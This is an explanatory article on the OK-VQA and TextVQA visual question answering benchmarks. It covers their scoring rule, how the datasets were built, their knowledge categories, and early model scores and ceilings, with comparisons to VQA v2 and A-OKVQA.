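# OK-VQA and TextVQA: testing outside knowledge and text reading in visual question answering

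## What is visual question answering, and how is an answer scored?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. Researchers measure how well AI models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with answers supplied by people. OK-VQA and TextVQA, both from 2019, have a narrower purpose than most VQA benchmarks. The questions in OK-VQA (short for "outside knowledge" VQA) require a fact from beyond the image, while those in TextVQA are about the words and numbers visible in it. Both take their scoring rule from VQA v2, an older, more general benchmark.

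A single photograph can prompt all of these kinds of question. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture with two cats and a television. "How many cats are in the image?" can be answered just by looking, and all three models quoted in the paper correctly answered 2. "What brand is the tv?" requires reading text in the picture. The right answer was LG, but the same models answered Sony, Samsung and Samsung. These are sensible guesses for televisions in general, and they illustrate a language prior, which is a model's expectation of the likely answer from wording and general knowledge, before it looks at the image. One could also ask which ancient civilisation held the animal in this picture sacred. To answer "Egypt", a model has to recognise the cats and also know something that the image doesn't show.

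The brand question is OCR-dependent, meaning that answering it requires reading text in the image. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts text in an image into characters. The question about Egypt is knowledge-based because answering it requires a fact that is in neither the image nor the question.

### VQA v2, the general benchmark

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task its usual form in *VQA*, with free-form questions and open-ended answers. They were dissatisfied with image captioning as a test of AI because systems could already write passable captions from a rough impression of the scene and statistics about which words go together. A question, by contrast, can be about a background detail, and its answer is usually short enough for a computer to check. The photographs came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of scenes with several objects in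 them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote three questions for each photograph. They were told to stump a "smart robot" that could already name objects, scenes and colours, using questions any human could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase, and almost nine in ten answers were a single word.

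A serious flaw of this first version was that a model could do well without looking much at the images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87%. People wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless the image contained one.

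VQA v2 was designed to reduce the benefit of language priors, the patterns that let a model guess an answer from the question alone. For each question, workers looked through the 24 photographs most similar to the original for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. When they did find one, ten new workers answered the question for it. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong. A model given only the question, trained on the old data, scored 48.2% on the old validation questions and 41.4% on the new ones. The strongest full model tested, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. After training on the complete new dataset, the question-only model still scored 43.0%, so language priors remained useful.

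The resulting dataset, released in full in April 2017, contains 204,721 photographs, 1,105,904 questions and just over 11 million answers, according to the VQA project's website. The project's code repository lists 443,757 of the questions for training, 214,354 for validation (checking a model during development) and 447,793 for testing. The project publishes answers only for the training and validation questions.

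The organisers sort questions by answer type into yes/no, number and other. According to *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics* (2020), over 37% of questions have a yes/no answer and another 13% have a number. The remaining half or so have answers such as colours, objects, sports, materials and places. The groups differ greatly in difficulty. Goyal and colleagues report that the 2016 winner scored 78.8% on yes/no test questions, 38.3% on number questions and 53.4% on the rest. Answering "yes" to every test question scored 26.0% overall.

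VQA v2 became the field's general benchmark because it was large, its photographs showed ordinary life, a program could score answers quickly, and a yearly challenge gave everyone the same hidden test. In 2021, Sheng and colleagues called it the most commonly used VQA dataset. The best model in their comparison scored 73.6% on it, against 80.8% for humans. The challenge series received the 2025 Mark Everingham Prize, a computer vision award.

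VQA v2 mostly tests everyday seeing, and some evidence suggests its questions require little else. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues showed 10,000 questions from the original dataset to ten workers each and asked for the youngest age group that could answer. Before building their own benchmark, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) revisited these judgements in *OK-VQA* and found that people aged ten or younger could answer more than 78% of the questions. This figure fits the published age bands, in which 55% of responses fell at eight or under and 83% at twelve or under. Workers chose an adult in only 5.5% of responses, for questions such as the make and model of a vehicle or the document needed for an activity.

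These ages are opinions, since no children were tested, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that they are best used to rank kinds of question. Marino and colleagues also treat age as an approximation of difficulty. A question can be hard for a child because the relevant detail is small or the wording is odd. Still, if four in five questions seem suitable for a ten-year-old, a model can do well on them with very little specialist knowledge. The check covers the first version of the dataset, but VQA v2 reuses its questions with additional photographs, so the result should carry over fairly well.

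### How a model arrives at an answer

Early models chose their answers from a list. The main model in Agrawal and colleagues turned the image and the question into two strings of numbers, multiplied them element by element, and picked the most probable of the 1,000 most common answers. That list covered 82.7% of the answers people had given. The model could not produce the rest, however well it processed the image, and this limitation would matter a good deal once the answers were shop names and licence plates.

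Current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) uses the term "large vision-language model" for systems tailored to image-and-text tasks such as VQA and captioning. Usually, the system scales the image to a set size in pixels, called the input resolution, and cuts it into small square patches. A vision encoder compares the patches with one another and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and some information about its surroundings. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the question and writes the answer piece by piece.

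Input resolution matters far more for some questions than for others. At 224 by 224 pixels, the encoder splits an image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the original photograph was 2,240 pixels wide, letters 40 pixels tall on a shop sign shrink to 4 pixels. The sign is then unreadable, though a cat in the same photograph would still be recognizable.

A separate OCR system can also read the text. It finds the regions of an image that contain writing and returns the characters in each. Each word or number it returns is called an OCR token and usually comes with its position. For the photograph with the television, a good system would return "LG" and the coordinates of a small box. It would not indicate that LG is a brand or that the box lies on a television, so the model that receives the tokens has to infer both from the image and background knowledge.

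A score also depends on whether the model was shown solved examples or trained on the benchmark. In a zero-shot evaluation, the model gets the image and the question, perhaps with an instruction to keep the answer short, and has not been trained on the benchmark's examples. In a few-shot evaluation, the prompt also contains a handful of solved examples, but the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, don't change. A fine-tuned model has had its weights adjusted on the benchmark's training questions. OK-VQA has 9,009 of these questions and TextVQA has 34,602.

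Fine-tuning can improve a model's real ability, but it also teaches the model what the annotators tend to ask and how they phrase things. Sheng and colleagues' tests of M4C, a model designed for TextVQA, suggest how much the training questions can matter. On VQA v2, M4C scored 67.7% when trained on VQA v2 and 32.9% when trained on TextVQA and a similar dataset. A zero-shot score and a fine-tuned score therefore come from different tests, even when they appear on the same leaderboard.

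### VQA accuracy

People give different correct answers to the same question. One says "white", another "off-white". The scoring rule that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, known as VQA accuracy, deals with this by counting how many of the ten annotators gave the model's answer:

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

Here n is the number of annotators whose answer matches. One match earns a third of the credit, two matches earn two thirds, and three or more earn all of it. Looser measures were rejected because software that compares word meanings tends to treat "left" and "right" as similar, and the measures used for machine translation need more than one word.

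According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, before comparing answers the program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", restores missing apostrophes and removes most punctuation. "The two" and "2" therefore count as the same answer, but synonyms count as different answers.

There is one refinement, and it changes the numbers. In a footnote Agrawal and colleagues state that they average the score over all ten ways of leaving out one annotator, to keep machine scores consistent with human ones. (A person who is also one of the ten annotators can be compared only with the other nine.) The official evaluation page has the same rule. The script *vqa_eval.py*, by aagrawal, in a copy distributed with the model Qwen-VL, carries it out as a loop: set one annotator's answer aside, count the matches among the remaining nine, divide by three, cap the result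 at 1, and average the ten results. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) has the procedure as a formula, which for an answer with n matches out of ten reduces to

score = [n × min((n − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − n) × min(n/3, 1)] / 10

The first term covers the n rounds that leave out an annotator who agreed with the model, and the second covers the other rounds.

If one annotator gave the answer, it scores 0 in the round that leaves that annotator out and 1/3 in the other nine, for an average of 0.3. If two gave it, it scores 1/3 in two rounds and 2/3 in eight, for an average of 0.6. If three gave it, it scores 2/3 in three rounds and 1 in seven, for an average of 0.9. Full credit takes at least four matching annotators, although the simple formula suggests three, because every round must still contain at least three matches.

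*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example of a question about how some vegetables were cut. Four annotators wrote "diced", two wrote "cubed", two wrote "squares" and one wrote "with knife". A model scores 100% for answering "diced", 60% for "cubed" or "squares", and 30% for "with knife".

Because scores depend on agreement between people, even humans score below 100%. On the 2015 dataset, Agrawal and colleagues measured human accuracy at 83.3% overall. It was 95.8% on yes/no questions and 72.7% on "other" questions, whose answers can be phrased in more ways.

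For TextVQA, Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, collected ten answers to each question and scored models with the standard VQA accuracy formula. For OK-VQA, Marino and colleagues collected only five answers to each question and counted each one twice, so a model's answer that matches one person's answer counts as two matches.

| Annotators who gave the model's answer | Score on TextVQA (ten annotators) | Score on OK-VQA (five, each counted twice) |
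|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 or more | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model whose every answer agreed with exactly one annotator would score 60% on OK-VQA and 30% on TextVQA.

Counting each of five annotators' answers twice, as OK-VQA does, makes the score on any single question coarser and more dependent on who was asked. It doesn't make the scoring twice as generous, because an unusual answer has fewer chances of finding a match among five people than among ten. If each annotator independently has a one in ten chance of giving a particular answer, that answer's average score is about 0.30 with ten annotators and 0.28 with five counted twice. At three in ten, the averages are 0.77 and 0.69, so OK-VQA's method is harsher on a fairly popular answer.

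Two other differences make it easier to score well on OK-VQA than on TextVQA. Marino and colleagues reduce words to their stems before comparing them, so "skiing" matches "ski". They also discarded every question on which no two annotators agreed, so each remaining question has at least one answer worth full credit. In TextVQA, at least three annotators share the most common answer on 97.9% of questions; on the other 2.1%, no answer can earn more than 0.6. A score of 60% on both benchmarks therefore does not show that a model's outside knowledge is as good as its text reading.

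## What does OK-VQA test?

Marino and colleagues introduce OK-VQA with a photograph of a teddy bear and the question "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" The answer, Teddy Roosevelt, is not in the picture. Beside the photograph they print three sentences from Wikipedia, one of which traces the toy's name to an incident on Roosevelt's 1902 hunting trip to Mississippi. The picture and these sentences together provide enough information to answer the question.

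According to the OK-VQA paper, a model has to do three things besides understanding the image and the question. First, it has to learn what knowledge the question calls for, in this case the origin of a toy's name. Second, it has to work out what to look up. A search for "the stuffed animal seen here" would not find much, so the model has to recognise the toy and search for "teddy bear" instead. Third, it has to extract the answer from what it finds, in this case a president's name from a sentence about hunting.

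This list describes a model that searches. A model can also skip the search and answer from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights. OK-VQA scores both approaches the same way, so it measures whether a model can connect the right fact to a picture.

### How Marino and colleagues built the benchmark

The photographs are a random selection from COCO, and workers on Mechanical Turk again wrote questions to fool a "smart robot". Marino and colleagues also required each question to relate to the image and need outside knowledge, and they told workers not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something there were. Five other workers then answered each question.

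Many of the 86,700 questions broke the rules anyway. Some asked for a count, some made no sense, and some did not require looking at the picture. Manual filtering left 34,921 questions, about 40% of the total.

To make guessing harder, Marino and colleagues next removed questions wherever more than five shared the same most common answer. Workers who saw snow in a photograph had often asked what season it was, for example, so "winter" was a good guess for any question about seasons. Questions on which no two annotators agreed were also removed. This left 14,055 questions, roughly one in six of those the workers had written, with 9,009 for training and 5,046 for testing. They cover 14,031 photographs, so nearly every question has its own photograph.

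Answering "yes" to every question earns some credit on VQA v2, but no single answer earns much on OK-VQA. An answer that is the top choice for five test questions earns about a tenth of a percentage point from them. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that this cap on repeated answers also makes the benchmark harder, because a model has few training questions with any given answer. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from rare answers and would remain even if the facts were easy.

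The annotators also found the questions difficult. The Allen Institute for AI warns on *Browse through OK-VQA!*, its web page for viewing the dataset, that workers often disagreed about the answers, and suggests that researchers can also score models on the high-confidence questions alone. Reichman, Sundar and colleagues later audited the dataset in *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2* and concluded that 41.4% of it needed correcting and 10.6% needed removing. The official revision, version 1.1, was much smaller. According to the institute's release notes, it changed how the answers are reduced to word stems and left the questions and images alone.

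### Ten categories of knowledge

For each question, five more workers each chose one of ten subject categories. If categories tied for the most votes, the question went into "Other", which holds 12% of the dataset.

| Category | Share of questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 17% | What phylum does this animal belong to? | chordate |
| Vehicles and transportation | 16% | What sort of vehicle uses this item? | firetruck |
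| Cooking and food | 15% | What is the name of the object used to eat this food? | chopsticks |
| Sports and recreation | 12% | What is the sports position of the man in the orange shirt? | goalie |
| People and everyday life | 9% | Is this photo from the 50's or the 90's? | 50's |
| Objects, material and clothing | 8% | What is the material used to make the vessels in this picture? | copper |
| Brands, companies and products | 3% | When was the soft drink company shown first created? | 1898 |
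| Geography, history, language and culture | 3% | What days might I most commonly go to this building? (a church) | Sunday |
| Weather and climate | 3% | How warm can it be outdoors in this kind of weather? (paraphrased) | 32 degrees |
| Science and technology | 2% | How many chromosomes do these creatures have? | 23 |

The four largest categories make up 60% of the questions, roughly as one would expect from COCO, which is full of animals, vehicles, meals and people playing sport. The overall score therefore depends little on some subjects that people associate with "knowledge". A model that got every science and technology question wrong would lose at most about two points.

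The categories sort questions by subject, and each mixes different kinds of knowledge. The founding date of a soft drink company is a fact to look up, but few people would look up chopsticks, and recognising a goalie takes some familiarity with how the game looks. Other examples from Marino and colleagues range from the inventor of a device in the picture (Frederick Graff) to the sound an animal makes ("moo"). Some hardly seem to need outside knowledge, such as what a man is jumping off ("ramp"). Marino and colleagues note that most of the dataset depends on knowledge from outside Wikipedia, such as common sense or visual knowledge.

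The facts also tend to be well known. *Fine-Grained Knowledge Structuring and Retrieval for Visual Question Answering* (2025) compares several knowledge-based datasets and gives OK-VQA three stars for the popularity of its knowledge, while a dataset about news events gets one. More stars mean more general knowledge, which a model is more likely to have learned in its original training. "Outside knowledge" in the benchmark's name means knowledge from outside the image, and an ordinary adult has much of it.

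### Earlier datasets with a fixed store of facts

Two older datasets also combined pictures with outside knowledge, but they tied that knowledge to a knowledge base, a database that stores facts in a standard form. Each fact typically links two things by a named relation, as in "cat – capable of – climbing trees".

*Explicit Knowledge-based Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier dataset, KB-VQA. Five people wrote its questions about 700 COCO photographs by filling in 23 templates, such as "When was the ... introduced?" Many of the blanks called for a word or phrase likely to have an entry in DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. Of the 2,402 questions, the team labelled 1,256 as purely visual and 883 as common sense. They expected a person to need Wikipedia or a similar source for only the remaining 263, about one in nine.

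For FVQA ("fact-based" VQA), the same group reversed the procedure and started from the facts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *FVQA*, describe how 38 volunteers worked through three steps:

1. Choose an object, scene or action in the photograph, such as a train.
2. Choose a correct and relevant fact about it from a list, such as "Train is slower than plane".
3. Write a question that requires both the photograph and the fact, with one of the two things in the fact as its answer.

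The facts came from the knowledge bases DBpedia, ConceptNet and WebChild. ConceptNet covers everyday relations, such as what a thing is used for, and WebChild covers comparisons. The dataset has 5,826 questions on 2,190 images. For 97.6% of the questions, at least two of three judges agreed that outside common-sense knowledge was necessary, a far higher proportion than in KB-VQA.

Starting from a fact makes the search much easier. *Seeing is Knowing! Fact-based Visual Question Answering using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) reports that the full collection has about 194,500 facts and that exactly one supports each question. In 83% of cases the answer is visible in the picture, so a system often needs the fact only to decide which object to name. Wang and colleagues used this structure in a system that sorted each FVQA question into one of 32 query types, ran the matching database query,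 and chose among the returned facts, usually by counting the words they shared with the question. Its first answer was right 56.9% of the time.

None of this works on OK-VQA, because its question writers did not work from a list of facts. The answer may be in an encyclopedia, a product catalogue, or no written source that a system would be likely to search. Marino and colleagues also argue that linked pairs cannot represent general knowledge well enough. For example, reducing the story of Roosevelt's hunting trip to "teddy bear – named after – Roosevelt" would lose most of its content, although that link would be enough to answer the question.

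This freedom makes it harder to tell why a model failed. FVQA records the fact behind every question, so a researcher can check whether a system found it, but OK-VQA records only the final answers. If a model gives the wrong president, it may have misidentified the toy, searched for the wrong thing, or misread a good source, and it gets the same score in each case. The benchmark therefore cannot separately grade the three demands that Marino and colleagues name.

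### The first scores

The results that Marino and colleagues published in 2019 are now of mainly historical interest. They trained four kinds of model on OK-VQA without giving them any outside source:

- A network that received only the question scored 14.93%.
- A simple network that received the question and features of the image scored 20.67%.
- BAN (Bilinear Attention Networks), one of the best VQA models of the time, scored 25.17%.
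- MUTAN (Multimodal Tucker Fusion), another leading model, scored 26.41%.

The winner of the 2018 VQA challenge had scored 72.41% on the general benchmark. The scoring rules differ slightly, but not enough to explain the 46-point gap.

Choosing from a fixed list of answers does not explain the low scores either. BAN and MUTAN could give only the 2,000 most common training answers, but Marino and colleagues report in their appendix that the top 2,000 answers cover 88.5% of the test set. The models usually had a right answer available and often failed to pick it.

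Marino and colleagues concluded that a clever model would not be enough and that OK-VQA "actually requires methods that incorporate information from outside the image". This is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. VQA v2 has almost fifty times as many training questions, so some of the gap could come from a lack of examples. Marino and colleagues tested this by training MUTAN on smaller and smaller portions of the training set, but that gives only indirect evidence about what ten times more data would do. Information from outside the image can come from a language model's training as well as from retrieval, which means searching a text or image collection when the question arrives, so their conclusion is not a case for retrieval in particular. *Boosting Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Structured Context Reasoning* (2026) lists a method that scored 51.2% on OK-VQA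 with the language model GPT-3.5 and sixteen solved examples, nearly double MUTAN's result.

MUTAN's scores varied widely by category, from 39.4% on weather and climate to 17.6% on geography, history, language and culture. Its next-best categories were sports (33.2%) and plants and animals (30.4%), and its second-worst was brands (19.0%). A high score did not always mean the model had used the picture well. The question-only network scored 25.7% on weather, probably because such questions have few sensible answers. In science and technology, the picture appears to have added almost nothing, since the question-only network scored 19.8% and MUTAN 20.5%.

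Scores for the small categories are less reliable. If the test set has the same mix of categories as the whole dataset, science and technology has only about 100 test questions, so a difference of several points between two models could be chance. BAN beat MUTAN by more than eight points on geography, history, language and culture, which has perhaps 150 questions, but trailed it overall. The scores for animals, vehicles, food and sport are more reliable because each is based on 600 questions or more.

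### Would better eyesight have helped?

A low score on OK-VQA might simply mean that a model failed to recognise what was in the picture. Marino and colleagues tested this by changing the part of MUTAN that processes the image. They tried three versions of ResNet, a common image recognition network, with 18, 50 and 152 layers. The deeper versions recognise objects more accurately.

| Image features | Score on OK-VQA |
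|---|---|
| None (question-only network) | 14.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.74% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.41% |

Adding the weakest ResNet to a model with no image input raised the score by 8.7 points, while moving from the weakest ResNet to the strongest added only 2.8. Marino and colleagues took the first gain as evidence that the questions depend on the pictures. They inferred from the small gains after it that the main difficulty is finding the relevant knowledge and reasoning with it.

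The first jump, of 8.7 points, includes whatever MUTAN gained from its better design, because the question-only score comes from a different and simpler network. A fairer comparison is between the question-only network and the simple network that scored 20.67%, which is the same except that it also receives the image. There the image adds 5.7 points, a substantial gain on a score of 15%, which supports the claim that the pictures matter.

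The inference about knowledge is weaker. All three ResNets were trained on the same kind of labelled photographs, and extra layers make a network better at telling those labels apart without adding many new ones. If a question requires recognising a particular monument or make of aircraft, all three may be unable to name it. Missing knowledge also limits how much better vision can help, because a model that can't link the teddy bear to the president it is named after will get the question wrong however well it recognises the bear. The test shows that slightly better vision did little for a model with hardly any knowledge, but recognition could well be what limits a model with a great deal of it.

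### A-OKVQA, the 2022 successor

Three years later, a team that included two of OK-VQA's creators published a follow-up, *A-OKVQA* (Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2022). The "A" stands for "augmented". The team described FVQA's questions as fairly trivial once a model has the fact. They considered OK-VQA better, but thought it still leaned towards simple lookup, such as "what is the capital of this country?", and that most of its questions did not need much reasoning. A-OKVQA has 24,903 questions, also on COCO photographs. Marino and colleagues state on the OK-VQA website that it shares no question-image pairs with OK-VQA.

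Its questions more often require a conclusion about the scene. In one example from Schwenk and colleagues, a man sits in a vehicle for people who cannot use their legs properly, and the question is what he has trouble doing. The answer is walking. In another, the question is what could block the door of a washing machine, and the answer is the stove in front of it. An encyclopedia can't supply that answer because it depends on the particular kitchen. A model must combine the fact that such doors swing outwards with what the picture shows in front of the machine.

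To get questions like these, Schwenk and colleagues chose crowded photographs, mostly with more than three objects, and required workers to pass a qualifying task. While a worker wrote a question, the software showed the five most similar questions already in the collection, to discourage repeats. The researchers then ran an existing model trained on VQA v2 on each question and discarded any it answered correctly as too easy. They kept the remaining questions only if a majority of three other workers approved. About 60% of the questions were rejected at some stage.

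Each remaining question comes with four answer options, ten free-form answers and three rationales. A rationale is a sentence or two in which a worker explains why the answer is right, including any fact that the picture does not show. The rationales partly provide a record of the knowledge behind each answer, which OK-VQA lacks. When the team gave human rationales to GPV-2, their best model, at test time, its score on free-form answers rose from 40.7% to 51.7%. With the answer blanked out of the rationales, the score was 43.9%, so much of the gain came from rationales that contained the answer. The remaining gain of about three points is better evidence that the explanations themselves helped.

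The multiple-choice format avoids arguments over synonyms, but a model can score well above chance without receiving the question. In the team's own results, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, scored 53.9% by choosing whichever of the four options best fitted the photograph. GPV-2, which did receive the question, scored 53.7%, and random choice scored 25.4%. Presumably many of the wrong options name things that are not in the picture. The same CLIP method scored only 2.3% on free-form answers, so the free-form score is the safer guide to whether a model has understood a question.

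Schwenk and colleagues also labelled 1,000 test questions by the type of knowledge they need. Most needed common sense about how people behave (a cart full of doughnuts suggests they are for sale) or visual knowledge (muted colours suggest the 1950s). Others needed everyday physics, such as the fact that shade is cooler, or a fact from a knowledge base, such as the country where hot dogs were invented. All six models compared did worst on the knowledge-base questions, the kind of simple lookup that A-OKVQA was designed to move away from. GPV-2, for example, scored 25.2% on them and between 39.8% and 44.1% on the other types.

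## What does TextVQA test?

TextVQA grew out of a practical need, since blind people often photograph things to find out what is written on them. Singh and colleagues state that up to 21% of visually impaired users' questions about their surroundings involved reading, such as "what temperature is my oven set to?" and "what denomination is this bill?"

Both examples come from *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010), which describes a phone app of that name. A user took a picture, spoke a question, and got answers from workers on Mechanical Turk, the first after a little over two minutes on average. Eleven blind iPhone users tried the app for a week and asked 82 questions. In twelve of these they asked the workers to read text, and in five they asked for a number or the value of a banknote. These 17 questions are 21% of the total, which is presumably where the figure comes from.

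Eighty-two questions is a small sample, but reading also matters in larger ones. In *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite an earlier analysis of 1,000 questions from blind users that categorized 17% of them as reading. In their own study of about 22,000 questions, workers marked text recognition as necessary for 45%. The figures differ largely because the earlier analysis gave each question a single category based on its purpose, while Zeng and colleagues counted every skill needed to answer it. For example, someone who holds up a tin and asks "what is this?" wants to identify an object, but answering may require reading the label.

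General VQA datasets had few questions that required reading text in the image. Zeng and colleagues put the share at 5.7% in a sample from VQA v2. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, put it much lower, at 8,000 questions out of 1.1 million, or less than 1%. The 5.7% figure is probably too high, because about half of the sample had equal numbers of yes/no, number and other questions, and because many of the questions counted as reading were about the time on a clock. Biten and colleagues note that about half of the images in COCO, the source of VQA v2's photographs, contain text, but the question writers mostly asked about other things.

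### Why the blind users' own questions were not enough

In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) had already released 31,173 real questions that blind people had asked through the app, each with ten new answers from sighted workers. Singh and colleagues considered this dataset too small because 58% of its questions were "unanswerable".

That percentage looks like a mistake. Gurari and colleagues found that 28.63% of questions were unanswerable, counting a question as such if at least half of its ten answers were "unanswerable". In their paper, 58.91% is the share of questions whose answers were of the type "other", meaning anything except yes/no, a number or "unanswerable".

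VizWiz was still small for this purpose. If 45% of its approximately 22,000 answerable questions need reading, it has roughly 10,000 such questions. *ROSA* (2025), a study of wrongly oriented text in blind users' photographs, uses a selection of about 6,300. Both numbers are less than a quarter of TextVQA's size.

The photographs also make wrong answers hard to interpret. People who can't see a picture can't check its focus, lighting or framing, and for 28% of the VizWiz images at least two workers answered "unsuitable image". If a model fails to find an expiry date in a blurred photograph, the blur may be the reason. Gurari and colleagues also removed more than 7,000 questions before publication, mostly for privacy reasons. They looked for items such as financial statements, prescriptions and addressed mail, so they probably removed many of the documents that blind people most wanted someone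 to read.

### Collecting the photographs and questions

Singh and colleagues took their photographs from Open Images, a large public collection with labelled categories. Some categories, such as billboards, traffic signs and whiteboards, tend to contain text. To find those with the most text, the researchers ran an OCR system called Rosetta on 100 random images from each category and calculated the average number of text regions it found. They then sampled photographs in proportion to these averages, so a category averaging six regions would get three times the weight of one averaging two.

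The rest of the work had three stages:

1. Workers marked the images that had no text in them. After the team discarded these and some unreliable annotations, 28,408 images remained.
2. Workers wrote one or two questions for each image. The instructions required that answering involve reading, but allowed answers that the reader had to infer or paraphrase. Whoever wrote a second question saw the first one and had to ask something with a different answer.
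3. Ten workers answered each question.

The second question about an image must have a different answer from the first, so a model can't get both right by always returning the most prominent word. The paired photographs in VQA v2 serve a similar purpose. TextVQA's rule gives only partial protection because many images have just one question, with an average of about 1.6 per image.

During the third stage, workers could also flag a problem instead of letting a bad question through. The four flags were:

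- The image contains no text.
- The entry is not a question.
- Answering it doesn't require reading any text in the image.
- It is unanswerable, for example because it invites speculation about what the text means.

Singh and colleagues removed a question if a majority of workers raised any of these flags. They also mixed in their own questions with known answers to identify careless workers.

The dataset has 45,336 questions, with 34,602 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,734 for testing. The training and validation photographs come from the training portion of Open Images and the test photographs from its test portion, so no test photograph appears in the training or validation sets. Most questions start with "what", and many ask for a brand, a name, a time or an author. Only 5.55% have a yes/no answer, compared with over 37% in VQA v2.

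Sighted people wrote TextVQA's questions, so the questions differ from the blind people's questions that inspired the benchmark. TextVQA's writers often state where the text is, such as on the top left of an object, which a blind photographer usually can't do. Zeng and colleagues found that many of the VizWiz questions that need reading are variants of "What is this?", so the model must infer that there is a relevant label to read. TextVQA questions usually make the need to read clear. A good score is encouraging for assistive use, but it doesn't establish that a model could handle a blind person's photographs and questions.

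### Hidden letters, rotated words and competing texts

In one example from Singh and colleagues, a model must identify the processor brand shown on the top left of the picture. The answer is "intel", but some of the letters are hidden, so it has to infer the rest. Familiarity with brand names helps here, but the same kind of language prior can also lead a model to guess instead of reading, as when models answered "Samsung" for the LG television.

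The second question asks for the brand of some crayons, and the word "crayola" is rotated. A person hardly notices the rotation, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their OCR system still failed on rotated text, scribbles and partly covered words.

In the other two examples, the difficulty is choosing the right text. One photograph shows speaker boxes with the words "bose" and "freestyle", and the question asks for the name of the Bose speaker style. A model that reads both words correctly must still identify "bose" as the maker and "freestyle" as the style. The other question asks for a licence number. The answer is "cu58 ckk", but the photograph also contains the words "western power distribution". A model can tell the two apart by their position or by the usual format of a licence number.

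Some questions require a model to reason about the text in an image rather than just copy it. To say which team is winning, for example, a model has to read two scores, compare them, and match the higher one to a team.

### How high could a score go in 2019?

Models at the time could answer by choosing from a fixed list of common answers or by copying words that an OCR system had found in the image. Singh and colleagues calculated the score each method would achieve on the validation questions if the model always made the best possible choice. They also measured how well people scored and how well a model could score by guessing.

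| Who or what gives the answer | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Humans | 85.01% |
| Perfect choice from the list and the OCR tokens together | 67.56% |
| Perfect choice from the 8,000 most frequent training answers | 48.46% |
| Perfect use of the OCR tokens | 37.12% |
| Pythia, a general VQA model | 13.04% |
| BAN, a general VQA model | 12.30% |
| The OCR token that occurs most often in the image | 9.76% |
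| A network that receives only the question | 8.09% |
| A random OCR token from the image | 7.72% |
| A network that receives only the image | 6.29% |
| Always "yes" | 4.48% |

The human score on TextVQA is below 100% partly because people word their answers differently, as on the original VQA dataset. All ten annotators gave the same answer to only 22.8% of the questions.

The OCR ceiling of 37.12% is the accuracy of a model that can answer only with up to four consecutive words from Rosetta's output, and always picks the right ones when they are there. If Rosetta reads "crayola" as "crayoia", this model can't give the correct answer. The ceiling is low both because Rosetta missed or misread some of the text and because some answers, such as "yes", are usually not in the text at all, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributes. Biten and colleagues cite a presentation of the 2019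 TextVQA challenge, which reported that 39% of the answers contain none of the OCR tokens. They mention the same two explanations without choosing between them.

Separating reading errors from reasoning errors requires a correct transcription of the text. For *Structured Multimodal Attentions for TextVQA* (2020), Mechanical Turk workers corrected and completed the OCR results for the dataset's images. Even with this human transcription, the paper's model sometimes confused small text with large text and had trouble converting the angles of clock hands into a time. *TextOCR* (Singh, Pang and colleagues, 2021) later provided about 900,000 hand-annotated words on TextVQA images and showed that the best text recognition models of the time did poorly on them, so the weakness was not limited to Rosetta.

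A model that can't copy any text but always picks the best answer from a fixed list of 8,000 would score 48.46% on TextVQA. This ceiling is fairly high because brands, cities and short numbers recur, but it is far below the 88.9% that a list of 3,129 answers allows on VQA v2. The text on signs and packages is too varied for a list to cover, and lengthening the list helps less and less as the remaining answers get rarer.

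Together, the two methods could reach 67.56%. This is less than the sum of the separate ceilings because about 18 points are available either way, since a word like "stop" may be both on the list and among the OCR tokens. Adding the tokens to the list raises the ceiling by 19 points, which shows how much even an imperfect OCR system could contribute. No model limited to this list and these tokens could gain the other 17 points up to the human score, however well it reasoned. Models were still far below this limit. LoRRA, which Singh and colleagues built to use both sources, scored 26.56%.

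### What guessing and general VQA models achieved

The low scores at the bottom of the table are a good sign for the benchmark. A network that saw only the question scored 8.09%, while the comparable network on OK-VQA scored 14.93%. A question about a brand or a licence number narrows down the kind of answer, but usually leaves too many possibilities to guess from. Singh and colleagues concluded that the dataset has no significant biases in its questions or images.

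TextVQA is somewhat biased towards prominent text, though. A baseline that ignores the question and returns the most frequent OCR token in the image scored 9.76%, slightly more than the question-only network. This works for the crayons, where "crayola" appears repeatedly. Biten and colleagues based one of their own baselines on a similar intuition, that people tend to ask about the largest text in a picture.

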